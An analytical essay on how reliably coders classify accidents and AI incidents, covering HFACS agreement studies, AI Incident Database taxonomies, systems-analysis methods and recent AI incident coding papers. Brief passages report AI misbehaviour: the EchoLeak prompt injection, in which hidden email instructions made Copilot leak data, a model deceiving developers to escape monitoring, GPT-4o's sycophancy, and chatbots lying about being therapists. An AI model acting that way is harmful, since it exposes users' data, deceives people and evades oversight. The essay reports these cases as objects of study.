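Plain percentages raise another difficulty because "agreement" can mean several things. Suppose ten coders classify an incident, and six say decision error while four say skill-based error. One researcher might report 60% consensus, the share who chose the most popular answer. Another might report 47%, because 21 of the 45 possible pairs of coders agree. A third might require all ten to agree and report no agreement.

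In *An Attribute Agreement Method for HFACS Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (Cotter and Yesilbas, 2018), three instructor pilots used DoD-HFACS to classify 347 reports of serious US Air Force accidents from 2000 to 2013. They first trained on the definitions and took tests until their ratings seemed reliable. Agreement between them was 72% in the last training round, but 53% when the researchers checked a random sample of the finished work.

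The usual version of this method counts a match only when all the coders agree, which is harder for three people than for two. If the pilots used yes-or-no judgements, 53% agreement among all three coders would mean that an average pair agreed about 69% of the time, compared with 82% in the training round. These pairwise figures are higher, but they are not corrected for chance, and agreement still drops after training. A research team that measured agreement only during training would have reported the higher training figure.

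The pilots were more consistent with themselves than with each other. In the random sample, each pilot's agreement with their own repeated ratings was between 79% and 93%. So at least part of the disagreement came from steady differences in how the three pilots understood the codes, which testing one coder repeatedly would not reveal.

*Measurement issues in taxonomic reliability* (Ross, Wallace and Davies, 2004) lists correlation as one of the measures that cause problems in safety research. Correlations between coders' totals can make agreement look especially high, because the totals can match even when the coders chose different incidents.

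Agreement after discussion is even weaker evidence. Two coders who talk until they settle every case will finish with 100% agreement, whether because the codebook is clear or because one of them gives way. Discussion may well improve the labels, but only the coders' independent answers show how much the outcome depends on who did the coding. The U.S. Department of Defense's current *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022) tells investigators to "be willing to deselect codes that are contentious". This is sensible advice for a board that has to finish a report, but it removes the disputed codes from the record, so anyone who compares finished reports will underestimate the disagreement.

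### Easier tasks and unusual coders

The same manual has investigators work out what caused an accident before they choose any codes. Many reliability studies skip that step by giving coders a list of causes, as Ergai did, which could overstate agreement by a large amount. Suppose, for illustration, that two coders find the same cause 80% of the time. If they then give it the same category 69% of the time, as Ergai's workshop graduates did, they will agree on both in only about 55% of cases. Any figure below 100% for the first step would bring agreement on both below 69%.

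Ergai's test was also easier because no category was rare. Categories are much less evenly distributed in real accidents, so agreement figures from a balanced test don't measure how well coders would pick out a failure that occurs in one accident out of fifty.

Agreement also depends on who does the coding. People who write a codebook together discuss borderline cases for months and remember what they decided, including decisions they never wrote down. Their agreement shows that they understand each other, but not that outsiders could apply the codebook the same way. *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (Carletta, 1996) raised this problem in language research, where readers had begun to ask for evidence that "people besides the authors themselves" could make the same judgements. Without such evidence, other researchers have no chance of replicating the results.

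O'Connor makes a related criticism of accident research, which tends to compare pairs of specially trained raters over many written reports. The everyday users of a classification system are squadron safety officers and others for whom coding is a small part of the job, so O'Connor recommends testing many likely users instead of one expert pair. A larger group also helps statistically, because two coders can happen to think alike.

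It is less clear that specialists are better at the task. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (Olsen, 2011) compared human factors specialists with air traffic controllers in a military setting. Both groups taught themselves HFACS from a workbook, then read 14 incident reports and coded the findings. Consensus was similarly low in each group. The brief training, the categories or the reports might have caused this, and specialist knowledge did not make up for it. Olsen concluded that the reliability of HFACS in small organisations was in doubt.

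Practitioners can both find the causes of incidents and code them, at least roughly. In *A Test of a Systems Theory-Based Incident Coding Taxonomy for Risk Managers*, Goode, Salmon and colleagues asked risk managers for guided outdoor activities to do both. The managers could identify and code causes at every level of the system, from the activity itself upwards, but had trouble choosing the right codes at the two more detailed levels of coding. HFACS coders show much the same pattern.

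### The 2017 letters

Cohen and colleagues' review found that most HFACS studies reported acceptable reliability. In a letter to the journal, Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected that the review listed three DoD-HFACS studies as "Reliable" when O'Connor and co-workers, who wrote all three, had said otherwise. They had found overall agreement acceptable only because coders were good at rejecting codes that clearly did not apply.

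Burnham also re-counted the 14 studies in the review and found that eight had not specifically examined reliability. Of the six that had, five found the system unreliable by Burnham's count. Three of the six were DoD-HFACS studies. Of the other three, two were unfavourable, and the favourable one used only two raters. Burnham added that in October 2015 the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents because DoD-HFACS was unreliable.

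Scott Shappell, who co-developed HFACS and co-wrote the review, replied that Burnham was judging the wrong system. Shappell wrote that nanocodes "are not HFACS" but details that each organisation adds to suit its own work. The review had tried to separate agreement on the original tiers and categories from agreement on nanocodes. Shappell attributed the poor results in some studies to untrained coders, altered categories, small numbers of accidents, and designs that made coders find the causes before classifying them. In Shappell's view, Ergai's study had since shown that properly trained coders could reach acceptable levels of agreement. Shappell thought the military would have been wiser to cut the 147 nanocodes than to stop using HFACS.

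Shappell is right that disagreement about nanocodes doesn't necessarily mean disagreement about categories. An aviator who picks "checklist error" and one who picks "procedural error" both think a skill-based error occurred, and O'Connor noticed that aviators who missed an expert's code often chose a similar one. But this can't explain Olsen's result, because consensus in that study was low for the original HFACS categories. Burnham's argument about the three disputed studies is also stronger, because Shappell's reply doesn't explain why they should count as reliable.

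Shappell treats having to find the causes as a methodological problem, which it is if the study is meant to test only the category definitions. But if the study is meant to show whether two investigators would reach the same diagnosis, finding the causes is part of what it should measure. High agreement on prepared statements and low agreement on real investigations could both be correct results.

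The US military later simplified some of the codes. Naval Safety Command's *Policy on the Collection and Analysis of Mishap Human Factors Data*, an agreement between the services' safety centres, lists changes for version 8.0. The working group merged "wrong choice of action during an operation" into "inadequate real-time risk assessment" because the two caused confusion and "spirited debate", and it expected this to improve inter-rater reliability. O'Connor's aviators had struggled with similar codes. Only 59% selected "decision making during operation" for the plane accident, and 68% selected the risk assessment code for the helicopter accident.

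Merging codes can raise agreement, but it loses detail. The working group also merged complacency into "inattention", whose definition now covers boredom, self-confidence and "over-reliance on automation", among other things. Two investigators who would once have disagreed over whether a pilot was complacent or inattentive can now record the same code. But readers can't tell from the total for that code how many accidents involved people relying too much on a machine.

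## The case that agreement on one label is the wrong goal

Burnham and Shappell disagreed about how reliable HFACS is, but both assumed that two good coders should choose the same code. McGregor (2021), in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, argued instead that reasonable people will have good reasons to classify the same incident differently, so the AI Incident Database (AIID) should support several classifications. Some accident researchers object to labels because they think investigators learn more by reconstructing how people and machines lost control of a situation than by categorizing the result.

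### Several classifications side by side

In 2021 the AI Incident Database (AIID) had one taxonomy, from CSET at Georgetown, which covered every incident then in the database. McGregor invited readers to propose others. The site now hosts CSET's second edition, the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF), and the MIT taxonomy. Each taxonomy's contributors are responsible for it.

Human coders have not kept up with the AI Incident Database. CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents for its harm taxonomy between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped. Only 188 incidents had GMF labels when Paeth and colleagues counted in 2024, so researchers could have combined the two taxonomies to study which technical faults led to which harms for at most a quarter of the database. The MIT labels cover 988 incidents on the database's *MIT* page, but software assigned them. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports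 that software has classified every incident in the database for a separate tracker.

The CSET labels are good evidence for McGregor's argument because they show how much can depend on a definition. CSET recognises AI harm only where an AI system's behaviour is directly linked to harm, or a risk of harm, to a person, organisation or other entity. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* give totals by sector with and without this condition. Arts and entertainment is the second most common sector among all annotated incidents, with 35 incidents against 28 for transport. Among incidents that meet CSET's definition, transport is second, with 21 against 19 for arts and entertainment. The ranking changes even if nobody has made a coding mistake, and CSET acknowledges that organisations with other definitions may reach other conclusions.

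However, hosting several taxonomies mostly lets people ask different questions. In the school weapons-detector case, a CSET annotator would record what happened to the student, and a GMF annotator would record why the software mistook a bag of chips for a gun. They could write entirely different things without disagreeing, because conflicting readings only show up when two people answer the same question.

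The AI Incident Database (AIID) also allows for some disagreement and uncertainty. Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently before colleagues reviewed their answers. The site has separate pages for individual annotators, and two of these, *CSETv1_Annotator-1* and *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, have the same questions. Annotators can answer "maybe" to many of them, including whether there is a clear link between the technology and the outcome, and can explain their answers in notes. When accounts of alleged discrimination conflict, they must mark the answer as unsure.

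GMF instead has annotators mark a label "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they think it likely. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) explains the procedure with an incident in which Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The annotator highlights the relevant passages in the news reports, then labels the system's goal, its methods and the technical causes of the failure. The goal was clearly translation, but the reports didn't explain what went wrong inside the software, so annotators had to rely on what experts know about translation systems.

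Such guesses are common because outsiders seldom know why an AI system failed. In the first 41 incidents Pittaras and McGregor's team annotated, 51% of the labels were "potential". The incidents averaged 1.2 goals each but 3.8 technical causes, which suggests annotators often listed several possible explanations.

A "potential" label is still only one annotator's opinion, and readers can't tell from it whether a second annotator would have suggested the same cause. GMF annotators also look up how earlier annotators labelled similar incidents. This probably makes the labels more consistent, but it could spread a bad guess from one incident to the next.

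### Telling a difference of view from a mistake

The AI Incident Database's editors welcome different taxonomies, but they expect people who use the same one to be able to settle their disagreements. They invite readers to report errors in the CSET labels, so they don't treat every disagreement as a legitimate difference of view. In the *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), they ask that the definitions in any new taxonomy be "clear enough to resolve classification disputes". They also discourage taxonomies that largely duplicate existing ones.

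A reader can't tell whether two coders hold different views or one made a mistake without knowing why each chose a label. Suppose one coder labels the court brief with six invented precedents as overreliance and another does not. The second coder may have missed a sentence in the news report that said the lawyers never checked the citations. That would be a mistake, and the coder would probably correct it once someone pointed to the sentence.

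But the second coder may have read that sentence and still think that lawyers in early 2023 couldn't have been expected to know that chatbots invent cases. The coders then disagree about how much checking the situation required, and rereading the report won't settle that. A codebook rule might, such as one telling coders to apply the standards of the profession at the time. The rule would produce agreement, but someone who rejected that standard could still reasonably object to the label.

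A third possibility is that the news report omits whether anyone checked the citations. Both coders are then guessing, so "unknown" would be a better label. Keeping both labels would make a lack of evidence look like a difference of opinion.

GMF is well suited to this kind of comparison because its annotators link each label to passages in the reports and explain their reasoning. Agreement statistics are less helpful. The pilots in Cotter and Yesilbas's test were each fairly consistent, but a coder who has misunderstood a definition will also apply it consistently. It is more informative to show coders each other's evidence and see who changes their mind, although some people will change their labels just to be agreeable.

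Nobody seems to know how much of the disagreement about AI incidents is legitimate. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between CSET annotators but did not remove it. They attribute some of the remaining variation to the annotators' different cultural and personal experiences, but do not estimate how much.

Annotators' views probably differ more on some questions than on others. CSET expects data on tangible harm to be more consistent than data on intangible harm because people can observe and verify an injury or a financial loss. Judging whether democratic norms were violated depends more on the annotator's values. Overreliance involves both fact and judgement, because the annotator has to establish whether anyone checked the AI's output and decide whether they should have.

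When a difference turns out to be legitimate, keeping both labels gives readers useful information. In the invented example with a kappa of 0.52, a database that stored only one coder's labels would show 30 cases of overreliance. If it stored both coders' labels, it could give a range of 20 to 40, depending on how strictly one judges the people involved.

### When people need a single answer

Sidhu and colleagues agree with McGregor about taxonomies, but they think legal definitions of an incident must eventually be reconciled. For instance, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can trigger a reporting duty in California before it has hurt anyone, while the EU's rules on serious incidents require actual harm.

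This seems right about definitions, but the line between definitions and taxonomies is less clear than Sidhu and colleagues suggest. They note themselves that under the EU's rules the deadline for a report depends on the type of harm, so a category can create a legal duty too. How people will use the label matters more. A researcher can count the same incidents in two ways and publish both totals, but a company has to know whether its report is due in two days or fifteen.

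Sidhu and colleagues also point out that analysts need a common taxonomy to find patterns across many incidents. The database could hold one alongside the others, as McGregor might reply, but somebody would have to apply it to every new incident, and CSET's team stopped after two years. The 2025 policy therefore favours organisations that intend to maintain their taxonomies and keep applying them.

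### Reconstructing how control was lost

Researchers who take a systems approach to accidents think accidents arise from interactions between many parts of a system, including regulators, managers, operators and equipment, so a label for one part leaves out most of what an investigator should learn. In March 2018, for example, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. A coder could reasonably label this overreliance, but a systems analyst would also want to know why one person was supervising the car alone, what the car did to get her attention, and how the company checked that its drivers were watching the road.

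One of several methods for this kind of analysis is AcciMap, which the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen introduced in the 1990s. The analyst places each contributing factor at a level of the system, from government down to equipment and surroundings, then draws lines to show which factors influenced which others.

STAMP-CAST comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who treats safety as a problem of control. It stands for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, with Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory. The analyst draws a diagram of who controls whom and what feedback each controller receives, then identifies where control or feedback failed. In the Uber case, instructions to the safety driver would be a control, and a recording of the driver that managers reviewed would be feedback.

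AcciNet, a newer method from 2020, starts from a network of the tasks that people and machines normally carry out, and the analyst matches each contributing factor to a task. Analysts who use AcciNet or STAMP-CAST may also classify the factors using a list of failure types, so these methods don't avoid classification entirely.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (*Ergonomics*, 2023) describes an experiment with all three methods. Thirty people who worked in human factors or safety learned the methods in a workshop and practised them on the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise. They then worked alone under exam conditions to analyse the Uber crash, with an hour for each method. Four weeks later they had a second round of training and repeated the analysis.

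The researchers compared each person's two analyses. To see whether different people agreed, they also compared the second analyses of ten of the more experienced participants. Their main measure was the hit rate, the share of the choices in one analysis that also appeared in the other, and they regarded anything above 0.80 as acceptable. They also calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes account of choices that both analysts rejected:

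MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) / √[(H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)]

H is the number of choices that both analysts made, CR is the number that both rejected, FA is the number that only the first analyst made, and M is the number that only the second made. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship. If the two analysts make the same number of choices, MCC equals Cohen's kappa. For the invented coders who each labelled 30 incidents as overreliance, both measures are 0.52.

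| Method and measure | Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) | Different analysts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap: hit rate for placing factors at levels | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| AcciMap: hit rate for linking factors | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| **AcciMap: overall MCC** | **0.49** | **0.31** |
| STAMP-CAST: hit rate for matching factors to controls and feedback | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| STAMP-CAST: hit rate for classifying failures | 0.43 | 0.56 |
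| **STAMP-CAST: overall MCC** | **0.47** | **0.49** |
| AcciNet: hit rate for matching factors to tasks | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet: hit rate for classifying factors | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| **AcciNet: overall MCC** | **0.48** | **0.34** |

None of the methods reached an acceptable hit rate, even when the researchers compared analysts' results with their own earlier ones. AcciMap's links between factors scored lowest. This is a problem for the systems approach, because the links are what an AcciMap adds to a list of causes. A typical analyst reproduced only about a quarter of a colleague's links, and about a third of their own after four weeks. False alarm rates were low for every method, but mainly because analysts had so many options to reject. O'Connor explained the high overall agreement on HFACS nanocodes the same way.

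Analysts agreed with each other most when they used STAMP-CAST. The researchers suggest that its control diagram and simple list of failures may have helped. The analysts also received fewer factors for STAMP-CAST (17) than for AcciMap (37) or AcciNet (35). The difference in agreement is statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the 90 comparisons per method count each of the 45 pairs of analysts twice, once for each of the ten people compared with the other nine.

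The two columns in the table don't cover the same people. The comparison between colleagues used only ten experienced analysts after their second round of training, while the comparison of people with themselves a month earlier used all thirty. This may explain the odd result that people classified STAMP-CAST failures more like their colleagues than like their earlier selves.

Most participants had little experience with the methods, which may have lowered agreement. Only two of the thirty rated their own expertise in STAMP-CAST as medium or high. But the researchers also made the task easier. They told the analysts what the contributing factors were, much as Ergai gave HFACS coders ready-made causes, and supplied the finished control diagram for STAMP-CAST and task network for AcciNet. They expect agreement would have been lower if the analysts had had to produce these themselves.

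Smaller studies of the same methods give a similar impression. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* cites Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson (2019), who compared four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. The causes that analysts identified overlapped by 65% when they used STAMP-CAST and by 38% when they used AcciMap. It also cites Igene, Johnson and Long (2022), who gave three teams the same healthcare case to analyse with AcciMap. The teams drew 15, 31 and 21 links. They were more consistent about causes close to the patient than about causes higher up in the organisation.

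These results give no reason to think that reconstruction is more reliable than sorting. The workshop graduates in Ergai's test had an alpha of 0.67 for HFACS categories, while the highest MCC between analysts here was 0.49. This doesn't prove that reconstruction is less reliable, because nobody asked the same analysts to sort the same accident with HFACS.

A defender of reconstruction could say that analysts don't need to agree, since two who find different links have together found more ways to prevent the next accident. The researchers who ran the experiment reject this. They argue that if individual analyses are unreliable, combining them adds false leads as well as real ones, and an organisation could spend money on interventions that do nothing or cause harm. They think teams might produce more stable results than individuals, but they didn't test this.

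### The evidence that reconstruction needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan adapt this kind of analysis to AI agents in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, where they trace an incident through a chain of causes. System factors come from how developers built the agent and include its training data, the feedback it received, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden commands, belong to the particular situation.

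Cognitive errors are closest to the harm. An agent may overlook something, misunderstand it, make a bad decision or carry out a good plan incorrectly. A coding agent adding payments to a website, for example, might not notice that the site already has a payment page, or might not realise that a subscription means charging customers every month. Ezell and colleagues use these terms to describe behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do.

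They illustrate the framework with EchoLeak, a vulnerability that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, even if the user did nothing. From public information, an analyst can tell that Copilot's filters missed the instructions, but not whether the model mistook them for a request from the user or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. An engineer would want to know which before deciding how to fix the problem.

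To find out, investigators would need Copilot's activity logs, including the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's outputs. They would also want its reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem, although these don't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Microsoft's documentation of its defences would help them judge whether the repair was adequate.

For agents in general, Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep complete, timestamped records of the system's inputs and outputs. Developers should also record each change to the model and its surrounding code, what the agent tried to do with its tools, and any errors the tools returned. Investigators may need to rerun an incident, so they should have access to the same model version and settings.

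Public databases contain almost none of this. Ezell and colleagues mention Luda, a South Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. The AIID lists the cause as "distributional bias", which is about as much as an outsider could say. An investigator with the developer's records might find out whether, for instance, bad instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers had contributed.

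Even developers may not keep the evidence for long. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers opt out of storage. These limits protect users' privacy, but if an incident takes a few months to reach the press, its logs may no longer exist. Paeth and colleagues warn that some facts will be missing even where the law requires companies to report incidents.

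Even with better evidence, investigators might not agree on a label. Ezell and colleagues admit that their categories can overlap, and they advise analysts to choose whichever category best points to a remedy, or to use both. For example, an agent's reward function, which scores its behaviour during training, is part of the system but also expresses the goal of the task. The advice is practical, but two investigators who prefer different remedies could then classify the same cause differently. Ezell and colleagues don't test how often independent investigators would reach the same account.

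In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company had complete access to the model and knew exactly what it had changed, but it could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, might have caused the problem in combination.

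## How far human coders agree on AI incidents

People who code AI incidents usually know far less about them than OpenAI knew about GPT-4o, yet they often report high agreement. In recent studies that sort failures by cause, overall agreement ranged from an alpha of 0.67 to a kappa of 1.00. At face value, these coders did at least as well as the HFACS workshop graduates, whose alpha for categories was also 0.67. But the samples were small, and most coders belonged to the team that wrote their codebook.

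Two of the studies drew mainly on sources other than AI incident databases. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) used Microsoft's own records to classify 156 serious failures in a company service that runs AI models for customers. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorted 50 failures into six classes. Thirty-six of the failures were real cases from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and press reports, and 14 were invented composites.

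| Study | Incidents | Categories | Coders | Reliability sample | Agreement | Did the coders write the codebook? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 695 involving AI agents | 12 failure modes | 2 | 139 | Kappa 0.74 to 0.93 | Yes |
| Jiao and colleagues | 1,331 involving children | 11 harm categories, and failure modes in 4 families | 2 | 150 | Alpha 0.73 for harms, 0.67 for failure modes; kappa 0.58 for worst-case flags | Their team did |
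| Li and colleagues | 499 involving generative AI | 41 harms, 14 failure modes | 2 | None, though both coded about 449 | No figure | Yes |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 service failures | 4 root causes | 5 engineers | 31 | Kappa 0.89 | Colleagues helped refine it |
| Bajaj | 50 | 6 classes | 2 | 20 | Kappa 1.00 | One did, one did not |

### Two authors and twelve failure modes

Wang and colleagues give the most detailed results. Two of them first tested whether they agreed on which incidents to study. They independently reviewed 50 random candidates and either included each one or excluded it for one of three reasons: the system was not an agent, it caused no actual failure, or the failure did not arise in its interactions with people. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.85. They then divided the remaining candidates between them, so for most candidates only one person decided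 whether to include the incident in the corpus.

The table shows the kappa for each mode in the 139 incidents that both authors coded with the finished codebook, and the number of cases expected in a sample of that size.

| Failure mode | Incidents among all 695 | Expected among 139 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | 88 | 18 | 0.93 |
| Unclear provenance | 224 | 45 | 0.92 |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 12 | 0.91 |
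| Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 8 | 0.91 |
| Boundary violation | 261 | 52 | 0.89 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 9 | 0.89 |
| Limited visibility | 38 | 8 | 0.85 |
| Insufficient control | 81 | 16 | 0.85 |
| Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | 54 | 11 | 0.81 |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 30 | 0.80 |
| No effective repair | 42 | 8 | 0.79 |
| Accumulated behavioral drift | 56 | 11 | 0.74 |

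The mode with the highest agreement, unclear agent role, covers cases where people do not know that they are dealing with an AI or what part it is playing. In a typical case, a chatbot on Meta's AI Studio claimed to be a licensed therapist, a claim that a coder can find in a news story.

Behavioral drift, which had the lowest agreement, is harder to establish because the coder has to know how the system behaved before or how it was meant to behave. One drift case is ChatGPT addressing users by first names they had never given it. Wang and colleagues called it a boundary violation, however, when Snapchat's chatbot said it had no access to a user's location and then named the nearest McDonald's. In both cases the system used personal information that the user did not expect it to have, so a coder might well treat them the same way.

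Drift is also the closest match for inconsistency. Agreement was somewhat higher for dependency (0.81) and undetected failure (0.80), the two modes closest to overreliance, and much higher for intervention or handoff failure (0.91), the mode closest to unpreparedness. This does not necessarily mean that coders recognise unpreparedness better than inconsistency.

The sample is too small to support that. Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals or raw counts, but plausible counts show the problem. Suppose both authors saw drift in eight incidents, only the first saw it in two more, only the second saw it in another three, and neither saw it in the remaining 126. With these five disagreements, kappa would be 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.96. For unclear agent role, a kappa of 0.93 would fit about two disagreements. The gap between the best and worst of the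 twelve modes could therefore be due to disagreement on three more incidents.

It is also unclear how many of the 139 incidents were new to the coders, because the paper doesn't state whether they overlap with the 200 used to build the codebook. If the authors drew the 139 at random from the whole corpus, about 40 would have come from those 200:

139 × 200 / 695 = 40

Wang and colleagues had already coded and discussed those cases many times, so they could have remembered the answers. In the drift example, if three of the eight shared cases were among the familiar 40 and all five disagreements were among the other 99, kappa for the unfamiliar incidents would be 0.64 instead of 0.74. Wang and colleagues may well have avoided this problem by sampling only from the 495 incidents they had not used, but readers can't tell whether they did.

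The highest kappa in the study, 0.95, is for whether an agent had low or high autonomy. Wang and colleagues used only two levels because incident reports seldom give enough detail for more. They acknowledge that this groups different situations together. For example, an agent counts as highly autonomous whether the user approves its plan in advance and can still stop it, or sees only a summary afterwards and cannot. Using two levels was sensible given the limited evidence, but some of the agreement comes from not asking coders to make finer distinctions.

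### The boundaries that failed

Jiao and colleagues compared two coders' labels for a random sample of 150 incidents before the coders discussed them. Agreement was highest for the category of harm, lower for the failure mode, and lowest for the worst-case flag on unconfirmed harms. The flag's low kappa (0.58) is worrying because it means the coders often disagreed about what a report had established, which is a more basic question than who or what was to blame.

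Jiao and colleagues don't report how often the coders chose the same failure mode, but the published totals allow an estimate. If the sample had the same mix of failure modes as the full corpus, chance alone would produce about 17% agreement. An alpha of 0.67 then implies that the coders chose the same failure mode for about 73% of the 150 incidents and different ones for about 40. The 95% confidence interval for alpha would run from roughly 0.58 to 0.76.

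This estimate assumes that the software treated the failure modes as unordered categories. Jiao and colleagues say that the software converted each label to a number, but they don't say which setting they used. If it treated the numbers as quantities, confusing category 1 with 9 would count as a worse mistake than confusing 1 with 2, and alpha would depend on an arbitrary numbering.

The coders had most trouble at two boundaries. One was between "contextual norms violation", which covers uses that break social expectations about safety or age-appropriateness, and "governance/regulatory noncompliance". Jiao and colleagues' examples suggest why. Snap put a chatbot into an app popular with teenagers, and it discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. They classify this mainly as a contextual norms violation. One of their examples of noncompliance is Amazon, which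 kept children's Alexa recordings after parents had asked for them to be deleted. That case is fairly clear because a regulator took action. But a coder who believed Snap had broken child-protection rules could reasonably have classified that case as noncompliance too, and few news stories will settle the legal question.

The two categories on either side of this boundary contain 398 and 227 incidents, together 47% of the corpus. The coders settled their differences by discussion, so the final split between the two categories depends partly on how those discussions went.

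The other weak boundary was between improper and malicious use, where the coder has to decide what the user intended. Malicious use accounts for 228 incidents. Jiao and colleagues call both boundaries "inherently contested" but don't report how much of the disagreement each one caused.

They also don't report agreement for individual failure modes, so nobody can tell how well the coders recognised overreliance. The sample of 150 should contain about 16 of the 146 incidents in that category. The evidence is even weaker for unpreparedness, because the published totals include only eight incidents of "inadequate oversight", the nearest category, and the sample should contain about one of them.

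Jiao and colleagues could have produced better figures without coding any more incidents. After a pilot, two team members independently annotated all the remaining incidents, so the team had far more than 150 pairs of labels to compare. By comparing all of them, it could probably have reported agreement separately for each of the larger failure modes.

Li and colleagues missed a similar opportunity. Both of their coders labelled about 449 incidents, more than three times the number in Wang and colleagues' reliability sample, but the paper's account of its method contains no agreement statistic. The coders met periodically to compare answers, so a statistic for the whole set would have mixed early, more independent judgements with later ones shaped by discussion. The most informative statistic would have covered only the labels assigned before the first meeting.

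Coders on one team can agree with each other and still define a category differently from another team. Jiao and colleagues modelled their study on Li and colleagues', and both have a failure mode concerning contextual norms. Li and colleagues use it for development failures in which a system doesn't meet its users' expectations, for example by producing gibberish, and it applies to 36 of their 499 incidents (7%). Jiao and colleagues use it for systems that people deploy or use inappropriately, and it applies to 30% of their incidents. Someone who compared the two percentages might conclude that children face this failure four times as often, but much of the difference could come from the definitions.

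### High scores from small samples

Ranganathan and colleagues used the company's incident records, runtime logs and postmortems (engineers' written reviews of what went wrong), which are much better evidence than press coverage. They assigned each failure to one of four root causes: infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model), or operations, which includes badly configured alerts and faulty rollouts.

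Two raters tried a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents, discussed their disagreements and revised the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. To test reliability, the team had 31 of these incidents, about six from each engineer, independently labelled again. The new labels matched the old ones about 90% of the time, and kappa was 0.89, with a confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.00. None of the other four studies published a confidence interval. The lower end of the interval is about the same as Wang and colleagues' figure for drift.

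A result like this probably depends on two or three disagreements. It also provides little evidence about operational failures, the category most relevant to unpreparedness. Only six of the 156 incidents were in that category, so a typical sample of 31 would include one. Inference engine failures made up 60%, and most of those were timeouts or exhausted resources, which leave clear traces in a log.

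The rulebook also removed a common source of disagreement. When an incident had several contributing causes, the engineers chose the one that appeared first in the incident summary. If a summary mentioned an engine timeout and then a missing alert, two engineers following the rule would both choose the engine, but they would both choose operations if the alert came first. The rule makes the labels repeatable, but it gives the summary's writer considerable influence over them.

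Bajaj labelled all 50 incidents alone, then recruited a machine learning engineer at Meta to label 20 of the real ones. The engineer saw only the six definitions and the incident descriptions, with no examples or discussion. The two agreed on all 20.

Perfect agreement on 20 incidents is still compatible with a fair amount of disagreement. If two coders disagree on 14% of all such incidents, the chance that they will agree on 20 in a row is:

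(1 − 0.14)^20 ≈ 0.05

So the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. With the mix of classes in Bajaj's sample, that rate would correspond to a kappa of about 0.82.

The engineer thought four of the cases were ambiguous but still reached the same answers. Two of the four involved invented legal citations or advice, which could count either as a fault in the model or as a safety and compliance failure. Both coders chose compliance because of the legal consequences. This is some evidence that the classes are clear, but weaker evidence than Bajaj takes it to be, because the definition of the compliance class already mentions legal risk, which would have pushed both coders the same way. Li and colleagues classified false AI-generated material in court differently, as hallucination together with improper use.

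The descriptions may also have made the task easier. Bajaj wrote a simple program that assigns a class by looking for keywords, and it reproduced Bajaj's label for 49 of the 50 incidents. Bajaj developed the keywords on those same incidents, so the result doesn't show how well the program would classify new ones, but it does suggest that the descriptions contain words closely tied to the classes. The engineer might have agreed with Bajaj less often after reading the original court documents and news stories. Bajaj also discloses citing a paper by the engineer on failures in AI agents, so the two may have shared some ideas about how such systems fail.

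An earlier and even smaller test was done for *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a taxonomy of AI security incidents. Two authors coded 16 incidents and revised the questions and explanations, then three authors tagged five incidents with the revised version. Their agreement index ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, which they considered good, but five incidents are too few to show how people would handle rare categories.

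### Why the figures differ

Better records may explain the high agreement at Microsoft. An engineer with a log can see that a request timed out, while someone reading a newspaper may have to guess. Yet Wang and colleagues reached kappas above 0.90 for four failure modes using public reports, so coders can agree closely without inside information. The Microsoft team also had fewer categories, dealt mostly with technical faults, and had a rule for breaking ties. Any of these could have raised agreement, and the study can't separate their effects from that of the records.

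More evidence might lower agreement by giving coders more causes to choose from. The mock investigation boards in O'Connor and Walker's study had plenty of evidence and still disagreed about which codes to select. To learn how the records affect agreement, researchers would have to give coders the same incidents with and without the records.

Another explanation is that visible events are easier to code than people's thoughts and intentions. The existing studies can test this a little better, because in some of them the same coders answered different questions about the same incidents. Jiao and colleagues' coders agreed slightly more about harms (0.73) than about failure modes (0.67), which fits this explanation if harms are easier to see. But the difference is small enough to be chance, and the two questions also had different numbers of categories.

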